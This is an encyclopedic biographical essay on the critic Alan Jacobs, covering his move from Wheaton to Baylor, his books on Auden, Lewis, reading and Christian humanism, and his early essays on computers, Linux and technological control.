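# Alan Jacobs: Career, Books and Path to Writing about Technology

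## What posts has Alan Jacobs held, and why did he leave Wheaton for Baylor?

Alan Jacobs (born 1958) is an American literary critic and Anglican essayist. He taught English at Wheaton College in Illinois from 1984 to 2013 and has taught humanities at Baylor University in Texas since then. His scholarship is mostly about the poet W. H. Auden and the critic and novelist C. S. Lewis, but many people know him for his essays on computers, social media and AI. In them, he asks how a device affects the attention and judgment of the person using it, which is roughly what he asks about books.

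### From Alabama to Wheaton

Jacobs earned his B.A. from the University of Alabama in 1980. His former student David J. Michael reported in a 2018 profile for the Jesuit magazine America that a professor at Alabama encouraged Jacobs to continue his studies, and that he applied to only one doctoral program, at the University of Virginia. Virginia accepted him and awarded him a Ph.D. in 1987.

The topic of Jacobs's dissertation is unclear. His CV from about 2018, *Alan Jacobs*, gives the year of the degree but no dissertation title. In *Baylor expands with new hire*, a 2012 article in Baylor's student newspaper, Turner wrote that at Virginia Jacobs studied how literature interacts with Christian theology, and also the history and future of reading. The second topic may have been an interest of his in 2012 that Turner mistakenly attributed to his time at Virginia. The articles Jacobs published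 in the years around the degree deal with Auden, the critic Stanley Fish and deconstruction (a school of literary theory), and none has a title about the history of reading.

Wheaton hired Jacobs in 1984, when he was twenty-five and three years from finishing his doctorate. The college made him associate professor in 1992 and full professor in 1999. He also held its Clyde S. Kilby chair of English. His CV lists no date for the chair, but he had it by November 2011, when Baylor used that title in advertising a lecture by him.

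Wheaton is an evangelical college outside Chicago, part of the Protestant movement that stresses personal conversion and the authority of the Bible. Everyone on campus signs a detailed Statement of Faith. Jacobs thinks this leaves a literary critic more room than an outsider might expect. In *dueling letters*, a 2025 blog post, he described a college founded on the idea that people who sign the Statement will go on disagreeing about politics, baptism, church government and predestination, and will argue charitably because they share so much else.

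On his first official day, at an orientation session in the summer of 1984, the man who ran a program that sent students overseas asked Jacobs over coffee how he meant to vote. Jacobs said he supported Reagan, and the man asked whether he was really going to vote for "that warmongering racist". Jacobs had assumed that theologically conservative colleagues would also be politically conservative, but by his estimate the faculty split close to evenly, much as the country did.

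Despite the shared Statement, the magazine *World* published a hostile piece about his literary theory course around the mid-1990s. Jacobs recalls that he had his students read controversial theorists charitably, working out what a writer was trying to do before deciding whether to disagree, and that his critic thought he should teach only what he agreed with. This is only his side of the dispute, but the approach is recognisably that of his 2001 book *A Theology of Reading*, in which the command to love one's neighbour governs how a person reads. Wheaton had given him a year off to study what it means to read lovingly, and he told *America* magazine that he doubted another school would have done so.

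When Jacobs arrived at Wheaton, he had been a serious Christian for less than five years, and a few older colleagues tutored him in theology and church history. The best known was the historian Mark Noll, who served in both the history department and the department of biblical and theological studies, according to Wheaton College's *Mark Noll, Ph.D*. Jacobs also met every week with a group of friends, most of them Wheaton colleagues, to talk about their work. His doctorate was in English, and this second training helps explain why his later essays move so easily between poems, doctrine and technology. He turned down better-paid jobs elsewhere and stayed at Wheaton for twenty-nine years.

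From 1999 to 2006 he ran the college's Faculty Faith and Learning Program, which dealt with how Christian belief bears on scholarship and teaching. In a post written after he left Wheaton, Jacobs said the job had shown him "far too many situations" in which colleagues and administrators treated non-white faculty with puzzlement or outright suspicion because they did not express themselves the way white midwestern evangelicals do. He gave the example of a black colleague who spent two weeks on a book with a class, decided that it had gone badly, and announced that they would do it again and drop a later book or two from the syllabus. Some students were furious, and some faculty and administrators began to worry about his professionalism. The colleague eventually left. Jacobs, who wished he had the nerve to depart from a syllabus like that, doubted that a white professor would have caused the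 same alarm. He proposed that Wheaton trust its own Statement of Faith by hiring people who can sign it gladly and no longer asking whether they fit the culture. He had earlier suggested, on similar reasoning, that the college be open to hiring Roman Catholics.

He also taught at a seminary of the Evangelical Churches of West Africa in Igbaja, Nigeria, in the summer of 1991 and at Regent College in Vancouver in the summer of 2006. In 2009 he was visiting writer in the creative writing program at Seattle Pacific University. He directed or co-directed Wheaton's summer program in England four times between 1994 and 2011. Hachette Book Group's *Alan Jacobs*, a publisher's note from his Wheaton years, lists grants from the Pew Charitable Trusts, Theological Horizons and the National Endowment for the Humanities.

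### The move to Baylor

Baylor is a Baptist university in Waco, Texas, and Jacobs had lectured there at least twice before it hired him. In January 2010 he spoke about the end of the book and the future of reading. In November 2011 he gave the Honors College's annual Drumwright Family Lecture, on how poets and novelists came to comfort believers and steady people in doubt. Galvan's *Baylor Honors College Presents Second Annual Drumwright Family Lecture* announced the talk with a description from Thomas Hibbs, the dean of the college. A year later Hibbs welcomed Jacobs to the faculty and praised him as a public intellectual whose magazine pieces and blogs reached people well outside the academy.

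Jacobs announced on Twitter on 24 October 2012 that he had accepted an offer to become Distinguished Professor of the Humanities at Baylor. Christianity Today (2012) called him "almost certainly Wheaton College's most public public intellectual" and noted that Baylor had gone on a hiring spree a decade earlier, recruiting prominent scholars from Wheaton, Calvin and other Christian colleges in the hope of becoming the world's leading Christian university. First Things' *Alan Jacobs to Baylor* called the move "A coup indeed for Baylor!" Jacobs had ties to both magazines. He had been writing for First Things since 1991, and Christianity Today had launched Books & Culture, the review that printed many of his essays. Christina Bieber Lake, a colleague in English at Wheaton, told Turner that many faculty and students there were devastated.

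Accounts disagree about when Jacobs moved to Baylor. He accepted the job in October 2012 and started in 2013, so accounts that date the move to 2012 are giving the year of the announcement. The America profile dates Baylor's offer to 2013, which cannot be right because he had already accepted by then. Jacobs's CV dates the move to June 2013, while Christianity Today reported August. Most likely his appointment began in June and his teaching began with the fall term.

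Jacobs's exact title places him in the Honors Program, while most reports say Honors College. Both are correct, because the program is part of the college, which has its own dean and houses several undergraduate programs. Baylor University lists the college's faculty under headings such as Great Texts, University Scholars and the Honors Program, and Jacobs appears under the last. Turner described the Honors Program as a supplement to undergraduate degree work.

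The reasons Jacobs gave at the time were mostly about teaching. He told Turner that Baylor would give him more flexibility than Wheaton to choose what he taught and researched, and that he was eager to work among a larger number of scholars in various fields. A few months later he told The Baylor Lariat (2013) that he was drawn to the Honors College's deliberately interdisciplinary model. He said that people who learn one field can become blind to what lies outside it, and that the aim was to help students in business or engineering do that work more creatively, without luring them away from it.

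Jacobs was a new hire talking to his employer's student newspaper and was likely to be gracious, so these remarks are slightly less reliable. But the America profile five years later gives much the same explanation, that Baylor offered to let him teach whatever he wanted. It adds that he had never felt completely at home in the Midwest and missed the South. Salary was probably not the only reason he moved, given the offers he had already refused.

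The freedom Jacobs praised at Wheaton may have been of a different kind from the freedom he hoped for at Baylor. Wheaton let him think and write as he liked, and even gave him a year to do so, but he taught there in the English department, with courses in British literature, literary theory and African literature. At Baylor he was to teach in Great Texts and offer an advanced class in theology and literary theory, and he hoped to take up subjects ranging from the technologies of reading to Auden. By then he was a contributing editor of The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, and The Atlantic had taken him on as a technology correspondent. All of these interests could fit more easily into an honors program than into an English department with a standard curriculum to cover.

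Wheaton and Baylor also differ in the religious commitment they ask of faculty, which Jacobs compared in a post titled "thick and thin". Wheaton's Statement of Faith provides what he calls a thick theological anthropology, a detailed shared account of what a human being is. Baylor asks its faculty only to be "in sympathy with and supportive of" its mission of joining academic excellence to Christian commitment. He thinks this wording is deliberately vague, and that an administrator could read it as requiring no religious belief at all. He says there are good reasons for Baylor's approach, and that he would not have changed jobs if he thought otherwise. But he does not expect people with such weak confessional ties to agree on a rich Christian view of human life.

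Baylor's Honors College, by Jacobs's account, also requires open and substantive Christian commitment, so his move should not be read as an attempt to get away from a creed. He likens the Honors College to Tom Bombadil, the Tolkien character who lives by his own rules within a much larger world. He no longer had to sign a Statement, as he did at Wheaton, but he still worked mostly among committed Christians. More than a decade after leaving, he wrote that he learned at Wheaton how to think about Christian education and that he still holds the convictions he formed there.

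### The Harrod Chair and retirement

In March 2023 Baylor made Jacobs the first holder of the Jim and Sharon Harrod Endowed Chair of Christian Thought, named for the Texas couple who funded it. He holds the chair in addition to his existing title. Once fully funded, it will be supported at the level of a $6 million endowment, according to Baylor University's *Dean's Update* (2023). The chair is meant to promote study of the relationship between faith and knowledge, according to Smith (2023) in *Baylor Announces Alan Jacobs, Ph.D., as Inaugural Holder*. Jacobs said at the time that Baylor's "model of Christian identity" allows intellectual freedom in joining faith to learning. This description is warmer than the one in "thick and thin", as one would expect in a press release about a gift.

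He is also a resident fellow of Baylor's Institute for Studies of Religion. At the University of Virginia, where he earned his doctorate, he is a senior fellow of the Institute for Advanced Studies in Culture. Cardus' *Alan Jacobs* lists him as a senior fellow of the Canadian Christian think tank. The New Atlantis' *Alan Jacobs* still lists him as a contributing editor, and his CV of about 2018 gives the same position at the Christian magazine Comment.

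Jacobs announced in *retirement* that he would retire from Baylor in December 2026, with pay through May 2027. The post was public by 1 March 2025, when the historian Fea (2025) quoted it in *On Retirement*. Baylor had been offering senior faculty a cash bonus, decent raises for their last two years and an exemption from committees if they signed a binding contract to retire two years ahead. They could also choose to teach full time for one final semester and take the next as a sabbatical. Jacobs had not seriously considered the offer until he learned that it would close in 2024, and he then signed.

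The closing date explains the timing. The deeper reason he gives is bureaucracy, and many of his complaints are about software: endless online forms, many of them obviously by "trainee or incompetent programmers", and compulsory online training every year. He says he loves teaching as much as ever, after what will be forty-four years. (That count starts a year or two before Wheaton, so it presumably includes teaching as a graduate student.) He also hopes his leaving will open a job for a younger humanist, though he suspects Baylor may replace him with an engineer or a marketing consultant, or not replace him at all.

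Baylor University's *Alan Jacobs, Ph.D* page still listed both titles in mid-2026, although its biography is years out of date and presents a 2020 book as his next one. Jacobs still listed the Baylor professorship on his homepage in late November 2026. He also wrote there that he no longer speaks in public, and he listed his long-running personal blog, The Homebound Symphony, as retired. His next book, *Tom and Wystan*, will be about T. S. Eliot and Auden.

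## What are his main books about, and for whom were they written?

Early in his career, Jacobs was publishing scholarship on Auden and literary theory while giving more and more time to essays and theological pieces for Christian magazines, and the switching disoriented him. He told the magazine America that he debated and prayed for several years over which audience to focus on, then realised that he did not get to choose. He had things to say to both his scholarly peers and his fellow Christians, so "you gotta learn to code switch". He later wrote for general readers too, including in several of his best-known books.

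### From First Things to Harper's

By the early 1990s Jacobs wanted more readers than he could reach through an academic journal. He came across First Things, a new journal of religion and public life, in a Chicago bookshop and sent it an essay on David Byrne of the band Talking Heads and the idea of a "lifestyle". To his surprise, the journal accepted the essay and published it in January 1991. English Language Notes published his "Auden and Merton at the Movies" that June.

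Jacobs says the essay suited him because it imitates the flow of thought, and he prefers to start writing without knowing where he will end up. His models were Lewis and George Orwell, whom he calls "moral essayists". From the mid-1990s he also wrote for Books & Culture, which printed his three "Computer Control" essays in 2002. His CV from about 2018 lists around thirty essays in First Things, the last from 2011, and around thirty in Books & Culture, which closed in 2016.

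That same year he published "The Watchmen: What Became of the Christian Intellectuals?" in Harper's, a general monthly whose readers he could not assume were Christians. He argued that America no longer had people, as it did at mid-century, who could explain religious and populist movements to liberals because they belonged, in some sense, to both worlds. The Berkley Center's *In Today's Troubling Times, Where Are Our Faith Leaders?* recalls the usual lament from his essay, "Where Is Our Reinhold Niebuhr?", which refers to the Protestant theologian who wrote on politics for a national public.

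Jacobs's short explanation for the decline of the Christian intellectual was that the Second World War had produced the type, which faded once the war ended. His longer explanation was that Christian intellectuals "chose to disappear". As David Sessions summarised the argument in Commonweal's *W. H. Auden, Jacques Maritain, and Simone Weil*, some became so comfortable in secular liberal culture that they had little to say against it. Others withdrew to Christian colleges and magazines and talked mostly to each other. Carol Howard Merritt, in The Christian Century, thought Jacobs's essay depended on the career of Richard John Neuhaus, the founder of First Things, who was supposed to have been the next Niebuhr.

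Jacobs (2016) wrote in *Francis Schaeffer and subaltern counterpublics* that a Christian intellectual wants to be both audible and free but often has to choose between them, a difficulty he faced too. He had kept much of his freedom by working for Christian institutions, and had tried to become audible through mainstream magazines and publishers. He believed everything in the Harper's essay, but it could not have included many of his other beliefs that he thought highly relevant.

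Many readers told Jacobs that the essay refuted itself, because he was a Christian writing in Harper's. Jacobs (2016) answered in *pigeonholes* that a few exceptions did not disprove his point, and that the magazine had let him write as a Christian only about Christians. *Speaking from the Peripheries*, a piece in First Things by its editor, R. R. Reno, made a more serious complaint. It pointed out that Jacobs had left out the collapse of mainline Protestantism, the older and more established denominations whose leaders thought of themselves as the conscience of the nation. Reno was certain that Niebuhr's generation had depended on the strength of those institutions.

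The theologian Alastair Roberts noticed the same gap. Jacobs replied in *a curious absence explained* that he had left the subject out on purpose, because he had only 6,000 words and several recent books had covered it thoroughly. This explains the omission but doesn't answer the objection, because if Reno is right, Christian intellectuals disappeared less by choice than because they lost the support they had relied on.

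Jacobs had also used the novelist Marilynne Robinson as an example, criticising her for an essay on fear that he took to be aimed at the secular readers of The New York Review of Books. She wrote to Harper's that she had composed it as a speech for a conservative church in Michigan and delivered it there. In *4 L*, Jacobs called this "very encouraging" and said it tempted him to withdraw the criticism or at least modify it a good deal.

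### Auden, Lewis and charitable reading

*What Became of Wystan: Change and Continuity in Auden's Poetry* (1998), which Jacobs wrote for scholars, takes up an old dispute about whether Auden's poetry declined after he left England for America in 1939 and soon returned to Christianity. Many admirers thought it did. In "The Love Feast", a much later essay for Harper's, Jacobs wrote that most critics now think Auden moved from one kind of excellence to another. The later Auden gave up heroic and triumphal poetry to write about the repeated and the mundane, and he worked out his own account of what human beings are. In that account, we tend to love what breaks our hearts, and we are animals like the birds, except that we have taken on responsibility for time.

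Jacobs has also edited three of Auden's books for Princeton University Press: *The Age of Anxiety* (2011), *For the Time Being* (2013) and *The Shield of Achilles* (2024). These are critical editions, in which the editor establishes the text and supplies an introduction and notes. Readers may want that help with *For the Time Being*, a Christmas oratorio in which King Herod takes pride in reasonably priced sandwiches and in truck-drivers who no longer carry guns. It puzzled Auden's father. On his blog, Jacobs quotes Auden's reply that he was describing the Nativity as an event that recurs whenever somebody accepts it, rather than as one might describe the battle of Waterloo.

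*A Theology of Reading: The Hermeneutics of Love* (2001), also an academic book, applies the command to love one's neighbour to reading. (Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation.) In an essay from around that time, Jacobs wrote that the law of love also "mandates charity towards one's opponents in argument", though, as in his theory course at Wheaton, charity did not require agreement.

He wrote his next two major books for a commercial publisher and a wider public. *The Narnian* (2005) is a biography of C. S. Lewis centred on the imagination. In an interview for Mars Hill Audio, Jacobs discussed Lewis's conviction that shaping a conscience requires training the imagination. *Original Sin* (2008) is a history of the doctrine that all people inherit a tendency to do wrong, and of its effects on literature, politics, music and education. Publishers Weekly's reviewers called *Original Sin*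 "brilliant" but *The Pleasures of Reading in an Age of Distraction* (2011) "tired and trite" (*Books by Alan Jacobs and Complete Book Reviews*).

Two more books belong to a Princeton series of "biographies" of great religious books, which are mostly histories of what readers have done with each book. Jacobs, an Anglican, wrote the volume on the Book of Common Prayer (2013), the service book of the Church of England. His *Paradise Lost* (2025) follows several centuries of quarrels over John Milton's poem about the fall of man. According to London Review Bookshop's description, nobody has managed to judge the poem independently of their attitude to Christianity. Readers have also used it to argue about monarchy and democracy, and about whether men or women are to blame for the trouble between them. Jacobs continues the history through Mary Shelley and Philip Pullman to comic books and video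 games.

### How to Think

In 2016 Jacobs was working on an academic book, probably *The Year of Our Lord 1943*, but the noise of the American election and the Brexit campaign kept distracting him. Everyone seemed to be shouting instead of thinking. He sketched a few blog posts on what thinking is, realized he had something bigger, and put the academic book aside to write *How to Think*, which came out in 2017.

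Jacobs believes that the need to belong is the greatest single obstacle to thinking. Following an argument can put people at odds with a group they want to be part of, and most people fear that more than being wrong. They can't avoid the problem by thinking alone, because everyone thinks in the company of others, but they can choose that company well. Readers might instead expect the book to be a primer of logic, as did the friend who interviewed him for The American Conservative's *Thinking Clearly With Alan Jacobs*.

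He relies on two lectures by Lewis for that choice. "The Inner Ring" describes groups that keep their members by threatening to exclude them, which discourages them from examining the group's beliefs. "Membership" describes communities that give people a secure place, which leaves them free to explore and doubt. Jacobs advises looking for people who are "like-hearted" more than like-minded. He also admires how members of the Yale Political Union, a student debating society, respect a speaker who has been "broken on the floor", meaning one who has admitted mid-debate that the other side is right.

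The book's best-known advice is to spend five minutes taking in a provocative claim before entering what Jacobs calls "refutation mode", in which a person stops listening and prepares a reply. Jacobs thinks social media make this problem worse because they push people to respond instantly and give them buttons for doing so. Waiting lets the first reaction pass, so that readers can understand the claim before deciding whether it is false. This is a way of reading charitably that requires no theology.

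Jacobs says he learned this from his own mistakes on Twitter. He admits in the introduction that he has deleted many tweets, but only after they had hurt someone's feelings or his own reputation for good sense. An unnamed acquaintance told the magazine America that, for someone who wrote so much about charity, he was "not very charitable online". Jacobs did not dispute it. He said that the platform encourages intemperate and simplistic responses, that he was vulnerable to them, and that it was embarrassing not to do better at his age and after so many years as a Christian. He had been using Twitter less and praying about when to keep quiet. Alexis Madrigal, his former editor at The Atlantic, saw him instead as the opposite of a writer of hot takes.

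The admission is candid but awkward for the book, because Jacobs holds that good thinking begins with the orientation of the will. By his own account, he had studied charity for two decades and still could not keep his will in order on Twitter. That suggests the choice of surroundings matters more than any technique. Similarly, when a journalist asked him how to think well on a television debate show, he had no strategy to offer, because he believes such programs effectively forbid thinking.

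### The Year of Our Lord 1943

Jacobs told his former student Robert Kehoe that *The Year of Our Lord 1943* (2018) began when he was thumbing through a little book on education by the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain and noticed that Maritain had given it as lectures in January 1943. Auden had lectured on very similar themes that same month, and Lewis gave the lectures that became *The Abolition of Man* at almost the same time. Jacobs wondered why Christians were thinking about education in the middle of the largest war in history. The question led him to T. S. Eliot and the French philosopher and mystic Simone Weil, who were writing along the same lines.

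As Jacobs tells it, the five expected the Allies to win and feared what would follow. Because the Allies were winning through superior engineering, their schools might come to treat education as training in useful skills. People trained this way would know how to do things but not which things were worth doing, and a society of such people might not withstand the next tyranny or avoid the next war. The five wanted a moral education that would form affections and virtues, as the reviewer for Front Porch Republic put it. Jacobs illustrates the opposite outlook with Robert Oppenheimer's explanation of the atomic bomb, that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about it afterwards.

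The five writers did not agree on a remedy. Maritain, Eliot and Lewis, the three older writers, hoped to rebuild a society on Christian tradition without forcing anyone to believe. Maritain tried to reach heads of state, Eliot the people who worked behind the scenes, and Lewis the general public through radio talks and popular books. Auden and Weil thought Christendom was finished and asked how Christian ideas could make sense to people who found them foreign. Auden told his students at Swarthmore College to look for the work they felt bound to do, even if everyone around them required something else. Weil distrusted every collective, including the Church, and thought her age had submitted to force.

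Auden encountered what they feared in 1946, when he read a satirical poem at Harvard and met its president, the chemist James Bryant Conant, for about five minutes. In his review for Modern Age, *Children of Light in an Age of Darkness*, Randy Boyagoda quotes Auden's thought at the time: "This is the real enemy". Boyagoda also describes a problem that Eliot and others faced at the Moot, a discussion group on religion in public life. Any plan to reform a whole society looked uncomfortably like the command-and-control state they opposed.

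The subtitle of *The Year of Our Lord 1943* is *Christian Humanism in an Age of Crisis*. Christian humanism is the view that learning and the arts form people well when they rest on a Christian account of what a human being is. Jacobs had proposed "Christian Intellectuals and Total War", but his editor changed it. He accepted the change but remains ambivalent, because Auden seldom used the word "humanism" and Lewis used it only for the early modern movement. He thinks all five of the book's subjects would have agreed that people don't flourish as units in a collective or as isolated individuals, and that Christianity best explains how they do.

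Jacobs moves among the five writers as themes come up. He says he would have bored himself to death writing a chapter on each, the normal academic plan. Philip Jenkins praised the "innovative structure" in an Englewood Review of Books review that Jacobs quoted on his blog. Terence Sweeney, in Church Life Journal's *Social Reform Isn't the Goal*, found the structure jumbled and said it was easy to lose track of who was speaking.

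Jacobs concludes that the five came a century too late. None of them had seen their proposals for education put into effect. Engineers had won the war, everybody knew it, and power passed to technical experts, an arrangement he calls technocracy. He sees the change in Henry Luce's magazines. Just after the war, Time could still put Lewis or Niebuhr on its cover. A decade later, the great man in their pages was John von Neumann, a chief designer of the digital computer and the hydrogen bomb.

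For this reason the afterword is about a sixth writer, the French Protestant Jacques Ellul. Ellul spent the war in occupied France, growing food for his family, preaching to a tiny congregation and smuggling Jews out of the country. He was only a few years younger than Auden and Weil, but he reached intellectual maturity when the struggle was over, and he saw that technocracy, not democracy, had won. He asked how Christians should live under the rule of experts, rather than how to prevent it, and hoped for what Jacobs calls "miraculous deliverance".

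Sessions rejects this conclusion in his Commonweal review, arguing that the Christian humanists were not too late. He says they were popular in the late 1940s because the American government wanted a spiritual cause to set against Soviet atheism, and talk of the inviolable human person served that purpose without troubling anyone who was building weapons. Sessions thinks their critique of technology was so sweeping that it left no room for politics, and that Jacobs repeats the mistake by retreating into literature. He points out that Jacobs passes over Weil's factory work and her writing about technology as a matter of who holds power.

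The criticism is strong on Weil, whom Jacobs has called the one indispensable figure in the book. It is weaker on Auden, who warned in a wartime review against using Christianity as "a spiritual benzedrine for the earthly city". Sessions accuses Cold War America of almost exactly that. Sweeney's complaint is simpler: the book gives readers who accept its story little help with what to do next. Jacobs may not have meant to give any. He told the magazine America that the book might be a fly in amber for people who care only about intellectual history, but that Christians could read it as a cautionary tale.

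### Breaking Bread with the Dead, and after

*Breaking Bread with the Dead* (2020) is for general readers, and Jacobs regards it as the last part of a "Pedagogical Trilogy" with *The Pleasures of Reading* and *How to Think*. He says the three books contain much of what he had tried to teach for thirty-five years. He announced the book with the subtitle *The Case for Temporal Bandwidth*, but it was published as *A Reader's Guide to a More Tranquil Mind*, which is friendlier but leaves out the main idea, temporal bandwidth.

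The phrase "temporal bandwidth", meaning the width of one's "now", comes from Thomas Pynchon's novel *Gravity's Rainbow*, in which an engineer proposes as a law that the more temporal bandwidth people have, the denser they are as persons. People who attend only to today's news have a very narrow now and can be unsettled by the next piece of news, which is less likely if they also live partly in the past and the future. Jacobs recommends reading old books to widen one's now, since nobody can read the books of the future.

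He had described the experience to The American Conservative in 2017, using a letter of Machiavelli's. In exile in the countryside, Machiavelli got drawn into silly quarrels with his neighbours, which Jacobs compared to spending too much time on social media. In the evening he would put on court dress and go into his study, where he questioned the ancients for four hours and forgot his troubles. Jacobs admits that Machiavelli is not the best role model. He offers the story as one reader's testimony to others, and it does not show that people who read old books are calmer in general.

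Old books are also full of opinions that a modern reader may find repellent. Jacobs counts this in their favour, because readers can close a book whenever they like, which makes it a safer place to practise patience than an argument with a living opponent. He is returning to the duty he set out for scholars in 2001, but now presents it as advice on peace of mind for people who may never have heard of hermeneutics.

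Jacobs's newest book is *Dorothy L. Sayers: Works and Days* (2026), a life of the English detective novelist who went on to write religious plays and translate Dante. According to the publisher's description on Bokus, Sayers was one of Britain's most prominent Christian intellectuals for decades, yet for nearly twenty years her readers could not have told that she held any religious beliefs. Jacobs wrote on his homepage that he could not in good conscience recommend the book because the copy editors had let through so many typos and other errors, and that he would link to a corrected edition if one ever appeared.

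## How did a professor of English come to write about technology?

Jacobs bought his first computer to avoid retyping his dissertation. He began the dissertation in 1984, as he was starting at Wheaton, and wrote two chapters on a word processor in a busy corridor of the English department. He found it hard to concentrate there, and the noise bothered the colleague in the nearest office. In the spring of 1985 he bought the original Apple Macintosh. He was still using Macs in 2010, when he recalled the purchase in *From Cursive to Cursor*, an essay for The New Atlantis.

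For a long time Jacobs gave little thought to how computers worked. He describes how that changed in "Computer Control", three essays that Books & Culture printed between May and October 2002. About two years earlier, he had been reading *Cryptonomicon*, Neal Stephenson's novel about codes and early computers, and had found a long essay by Stephenson on the book's website. The essay borrows two peoples from H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, the idle Eloi and the underground Morlocks who keep the machinery running. In Stephenson's version, a few Morlocks run the world because they understand how things work, and everyone else is an Eloi who picks up the gist from electronic media. Jacobs had thought of himself as "a kind of minor-league Morlock", mainly because his colleagues in the humanities knew even less than he did, but after reading the essay he saw that he was an Eloi.

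According to the profile in America, Jacobs began thinking seriously about technology somewhat earlier, in the late 1990s, when he taught himself to code. The coding is hard to reconcile with his 2002 essays, where he wrote that it would take a miracle for him to learn a few programming skills. Perhaps he meant making web pages, or the profile dates a later effort a few years too early. But the late 1990s is about right for his interest in technology, because Books & Culture published his *Revenge of the Scroll* in its first issue of 1998.

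In *Revenge of the Scroll*, Jacobs reviews Alberto Manguel's *A History of Reading* but soon turns to how the physical form of a book affects its reader. He noted that the early church almost always copied its Scriptures into codices (bound pages, like a modern book), while pagans mostly kept to scrolls, and he connected this with the Christian belief that the Bible is a unity. Computers had brought scrolling back. An electronic Bible opened on a screen of links, one for each biblical book, which reminded him of the cabinets in which the ancients stored their scrolls. He also worried that few readers of a long and difficult text could resist following a brightly coloured link away from it.

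He then tested some electronic books that the company Voyager sold on floppy disks. He read them in bed with a laptop on his stomach and found them good for finding a word or taking notes, but bad for comparing passages far apart. He liked the idea of reading one on a beach at night, until he realized that by bringing the laptop he would also be bringing his work.

Jacobs was already writing about screens and attention before he read Stephenson. Around 2000, he also became curious about the software behind the screen. He later started a blog on these subjects for The New Atlantis, and wrote in his opening post (2008) that many of his thoughts had begun about eight years earlier, with his experiments in Linux.

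### Who writes the rules?

The first essay of the series, *Computer Control*, opens with Music Mouse, a program the composer Laurie Spiegel wrote in 1986. The user moves a mouse and the software handles much of the harmony. Richard Lanham, a professor of rhetoric, admired it for letting people without musical training make music. Jacobs enjoyed the program but did not feel he was making music with it, any more than he was playing football when he played a computer football game. Spiegel had done nearly all the work in advance, which made him at best "a very junior partner".

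He had similar doubts about the literary scholar George Landow's belief that hyperlinks free readers from the narrow, linear habits of print. Landow was describing the browsers of the time, where clicking a link hid one page behind another. With larger and sharper monitors, programmers might have arranged the pages side by side, and Jacobs thought that scholars would then have praised links for different reasons. He was troubled that people seemed to adopt whatever their equipment could do as a goal. He raised the same worry about David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist who hoped that software would become "transparent" to its users' wishes. Jacobs asked whether, if that ever happened, the computer would have adapted to him or he would have gradually adapted to the computer.

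Jacobs might never become a true Morlock, however hard he studied, because true Morlocks may not exist. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis had explained that a large system can be beyond the understanding of any one of its builders. Engineers get round this by dividing the work into modules that obey a common set of "design rules". The science writer Steven Johnson compared the results to an ant colony, where order emerges without any ant directing the others. He thought that children who played certain computer games were learning to tolerate being out of control, and Jacobs considered whether he should learn to tolerate it too.

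He stopped when he considered that somebody writes the design rules. He drew on Lawrence Lessig, a law professor whose book *Code* argues that the internet has no nature, only an architecture that people wrote and could have written differently. Jacobs added a point from Christian doctrine, that the people who write code are "flawed and fallen", like those who use it. His example was Steve Grand, the designer of a game in which digital creatures evolve. Grand expected intelligent machines to be free of envy and unhappiness because programmers would make them enjoy their work, and Jacobs wondered ironically why God hadn't thought of that.

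By 2002 Lessig believed that Microsoft and AOL Time Warner were taking control of the architecture. AOL soon faded, but the argument does not depend on which companies have the power. Jacobs kept buying Macs even though he accepted Stephenson's description of Apple as a "control freak" that locked its software to its hardware, so he could not claim that choosing Apple had kept him free of such control.

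### Linux and the Cyber-Amish

Jacobs thought he could remember the moment when he decided to do something about it. As he told it in the second essay, *Life Among the Cyber-Amish*, he had bought Microsoft Office to exchange files with friends and colleagues, but Word's automatic settings kept wrongly predicting what he wanted to do. He spent a lot of time turning them off. Eventually he caught himself leaving a paragraph in a format he disliked because changing it was too much trouble, and he realised he was becoming the passive user Microsoft wanted.

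The alternative was open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. Its great success was Linux, an operating system (the basic software on which other programs run) that Linus Torvalds started writing in 1991 as a student in Helsinki. Volunteers around the world found its faults and extended it. Jacobs called them the "Cyber-Amish" because, like the Amish, they wanted technology on a scale that left power with individuals and small communities, rather than no technology at all. He knew the comparison had limits. By then Linux was running a large share of the world's web servers, and IBM was advertising it on television.

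His own attempt to join them went badly. Wheaton's computing department lent him a dusty old Gateway PC, and he installed a version called Corel Linux on it. But he had no internet connection for it, and he came to hate the sight of the machine, which he named Behemoth. He bought a cheap IBM laptop instead. Linux Mandrake would not install on it, and Corel stopped after asking for his username. Three compact versions from the internet failed, as did a newer copy of Mandrake that he borrowed from a friend. Finally he paid thirty dollars for a German version, SuSE, which installed without any problems.

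Then he couldn't back up his work, because Linux did not recognise his floppy drive or his Zip drive. A colleague who knew Linux well connected him to the campus network, but it was difficult enough to convince Jacobs that he would never have managed it alone. His greatest triumph was repairing the system, using instructions he looked up on his Mac, after he had shut it down improperly. At the end of the essay the Zip drive still didn't work, and he was unsure whether his new knowledge had been worth the time.

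He also suspected that the experience was about to disappear. Linux was getting easier to install, and Apple had built its new operating system, OS X, on a version of Unix, the older system that Linux imitates. Some programmers complained that big companies were co-opting their rebellion. Jacobs replied with a question that the literary theorist Gerald Graff had asked about the 1960s, whether being co-opted was just an unflattering name for success. But Jacobs admitted that users who no longer had to solve problems would learn less about their machines.

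### Resistance

The last essay, *The Virtues of Resistance*, begins with a letter that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, sent to Gelernter in 1995, two years after badly wounding him with a mail bomb. Kaczynski mocked the idea that a computerised world was inevitable. He wrote that it was inevitable only because people like Gelernter made it so, and that one might as well excuse thieves because theft is inevitable. Jacobs answered that theft is a crime, whereas a computer is a product that people can use well or badly. This answers the comparison with theft but not the point about inevitability. Jacobs had argued through much of his first essay that people build the digital world and could build it differently, yet he now assumed that computers would keep becoming more central whatever anyone did.

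He thought, in any case, that "technology" was too broad a word for what worried him, and he took a narrower one, information, from the philosopher Albert Borgmann. Borgmann distinguishes three kinds:

- Information about reality, such as a report or a record.
- Information for reality, such as a recipe, a building plan or a musical score.
- Information as reality, such as a compact disc, which is so detailed that it can take the place of the thing it records.

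Borgmann feared that the recordings were coming to rival the world itself. His best example was a CD-ROM of the National Gallery in London, which showed the paintings without Trafalgar Square and the rest of London around them. Jacobs agreed that this was a real loss, but complained that Borgmann was vague about what computers do to scholars and said too little about people who have no hope of getting to London.

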